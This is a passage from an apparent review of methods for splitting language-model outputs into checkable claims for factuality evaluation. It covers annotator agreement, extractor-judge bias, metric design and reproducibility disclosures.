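Earlier frameworks gave each extractor model its own prompt. Tran and colleagues report that this caused gaps of up to 0.14 in Semantic-F1, where 1 is a perfect match. They gave every model the same prompt instead. A study that compares extractor models using different prompts may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of the prompts, though a shared prompt can also suit one model better than another.

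The obvious way to test these automatic scores is to compare them with people's judgments, which is useful only if people agree with one another. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for its own automatic evaluators of unit quality and reports that their scores aligned with human judgments.

### Whether people agree on the units

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and ChatGPT split ChatGPT's answers into claims. The number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences, with ChatGPT producing more claims than people for 48 and fewer for 18. For the other 211 sentences, the number of claims was the same and the wording was very similar.

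This probably overstates the agreement, because the annotators edited claims that ChatGPT had already extracted. Someone who would have written two claims may well accept a reasonable list of three. Wang and colleagues describe "atomic" as subjective and ambiguous, noting that a checker could treat "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king" as one claim or two.

Agreement was much less consistent when annotators started from the plain text. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely among people, among language models, and between the two. Annotators differed most over how finely to split sentences with "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every unit that depends on it. Only three documents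 had two human annotators. Ordinary prose might also be easier to split consistently, because administrative rules contain many conditions.

Measured agreement also depends on how units are matched. Schmidt and colleagues match each unit with at most one unit in the other list, so splitting one unit into three counts as disagreement even if the meaning is the same. Tran and colleagues reject one-to-one matching for this reason.

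Deciding which units to check can be harder than checking them. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people annotate answers to questions about videos. Two annotators agreed 73.7 percent of the time on whether a unit was verifiable, and 86.1 percent on whether the cited parts of the video supported it. But disagreement about units doesn't always change the final score much. When the Pyramid method's inventors split the same summaries differently, they still got similar scores.

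### When the same model extracts and judges

Wan and colleagues also compared automatic splits with 635 decompositions that they describe as human-written. According to their appendix, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first drafts and two people revised them. Gemini-3-Pro's splits matched the revised decompositions best, with an F1 of 81.8, compared with 81.4 for Gemini-3-Flash and 81.0 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The score counts shared words, so any draft wording that survived revision would raise Gemini-3-Pro's score. The gaps are small enough that this could account for its whole lead.

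In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, GPT-4o wrote the units, listed the elements and judged the results. All four extractors used GPT-4o, so using it as the judge doesn't obviously favour any of them. But a model that misreads a sentence when splitting it will probably misread it the same way when judging the split, and so miss the error. The judging prompts also reflect their designers' idea of what is verifiable, and Claimify is based on the same idea.

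The researchers checked samples by hand. They disagreed with 5 of 80 verdicts on whether a unit followed from the text, agreed with 97 percent of the coverage labels in 80 sentences, and accepted 76 of 80 rewrites with added context. This agreement is high enough to trust the large differences, such as VeriScore's low coverage, but not to settle a gap of 2 percentage points.

A measure is least informative about an extractor that researchers trained to do well on it. *DecMetrics* adds its three scores, with equal weights by default, to get a training reward for a new extractor. Completeness and correctness can't exceed 1, but entropy has no fixed limit, and doubling the number of distinct units raises it by about 0.69. Training on this reward could therefore make the extractor split more finely than anyone needs. A fairer test would use a judge from a different model family and reference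 lists that people wrote from scratch.

### Whether one decomposition is best

Wanner and colleagues argue that the best decomposition gives the most reliable estimate of a text's "true" factual precision. This is convincing when the extractor makes mistakes. PredPatt, for example, produced nonsense units that lowered its scores but weren't evidence of errors by the models that wrote the biographies. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing every unit that the original sentence doesn't support, which is sensible as long as the checker is given any context the extractor used.

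The argument is weaker when both decompositions are faithful. In the Ana Ruiz example, the atomic facts and the self-contained claims scored differently partly because they treated a sale with one wrong detail differently, and neither treatment is a mistake. Quality tests can rule out bad lists, but they don't show how much credit a nearly correct statement deserves. DecompScore doesn't show this either, since the methods it ranks highest and lowest, the Russellian and WiCE prompts, gave the same average factual precision.

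Wanner and colleagues favour small units because they want to locate errors, so their definition of quality assumes that purpose. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made the opposite trade-off in *What and Whose Knowledge?* because they wanted to know how varied the claims in language models' answers are. They tried three extraction prompts on three-sentence passages. A language model rated the quality of the claims from 1 to 5 and counted missing claims.

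| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of claims (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.67 | 4.69 |
| Missing claims per passage | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

They chose the third prompt because they valued faithful claims over complete lists, and they were going to discard some claims anyway to make the samples comparable. The first prompt would probably be better for a factuality test, where a missing claim may be the false one. It misses about 6 claims per 100 passages instead of 25, and its quality rating is only 0.11 lower. These ratings are approximate, since the judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.60 for quality and 0.68 for missing claims.

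### What to disclose

Since the right unit depends on the purpose, researchers should explain why they chose their units and give enough detail for others to repeat the measurement. At present, repeating a measurement is often impossible. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods, one had no public code, and some of the released code used different settings from the paper. The original judge for one experiment was no longer available, so they replaced it. They wrote to all five research teams, but only one had replied by the time they published.

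They recommend reporting the number of claims, the refusal rate and a score that accounts for relevance, and releasing code that matches the paper. The evidence about extractors suggests a longer list:

| What to disclose | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the extractor and checker | Companies update and withdraw models |
| Full prompts, including the worked examples | The examples can affect the split more than the instruction does |
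| How much surrounding text the extractor received | It determines which names and dates the extractor can fill in |
| Rules for skipping, filtering and merging units | They change the denominator |
| The source of evidence and the date of the search | A true claim fails if the search doesn't find support |
| How the verdicts become a score, including *K*, any length penalty and the treatment of empty lists | The same verdicts can produce very different scores |
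| Units per response, and the share of responses with none | High precision may come from a few short answers |
| Results of a manual check for unfaithful and missing units | Readers can see how much of the score may come from the extractor |

Even with all these details, a second run may produce a different list of units, as it often did for Amatya and colleagues. So researchers should also publish the units, with the evidence and verdict for each, so that others can recalculate the score or try a different checker on the same list. Repeating the extraction a few times would show how much the score varies by chance, and whether the gap between two models is larger than that.
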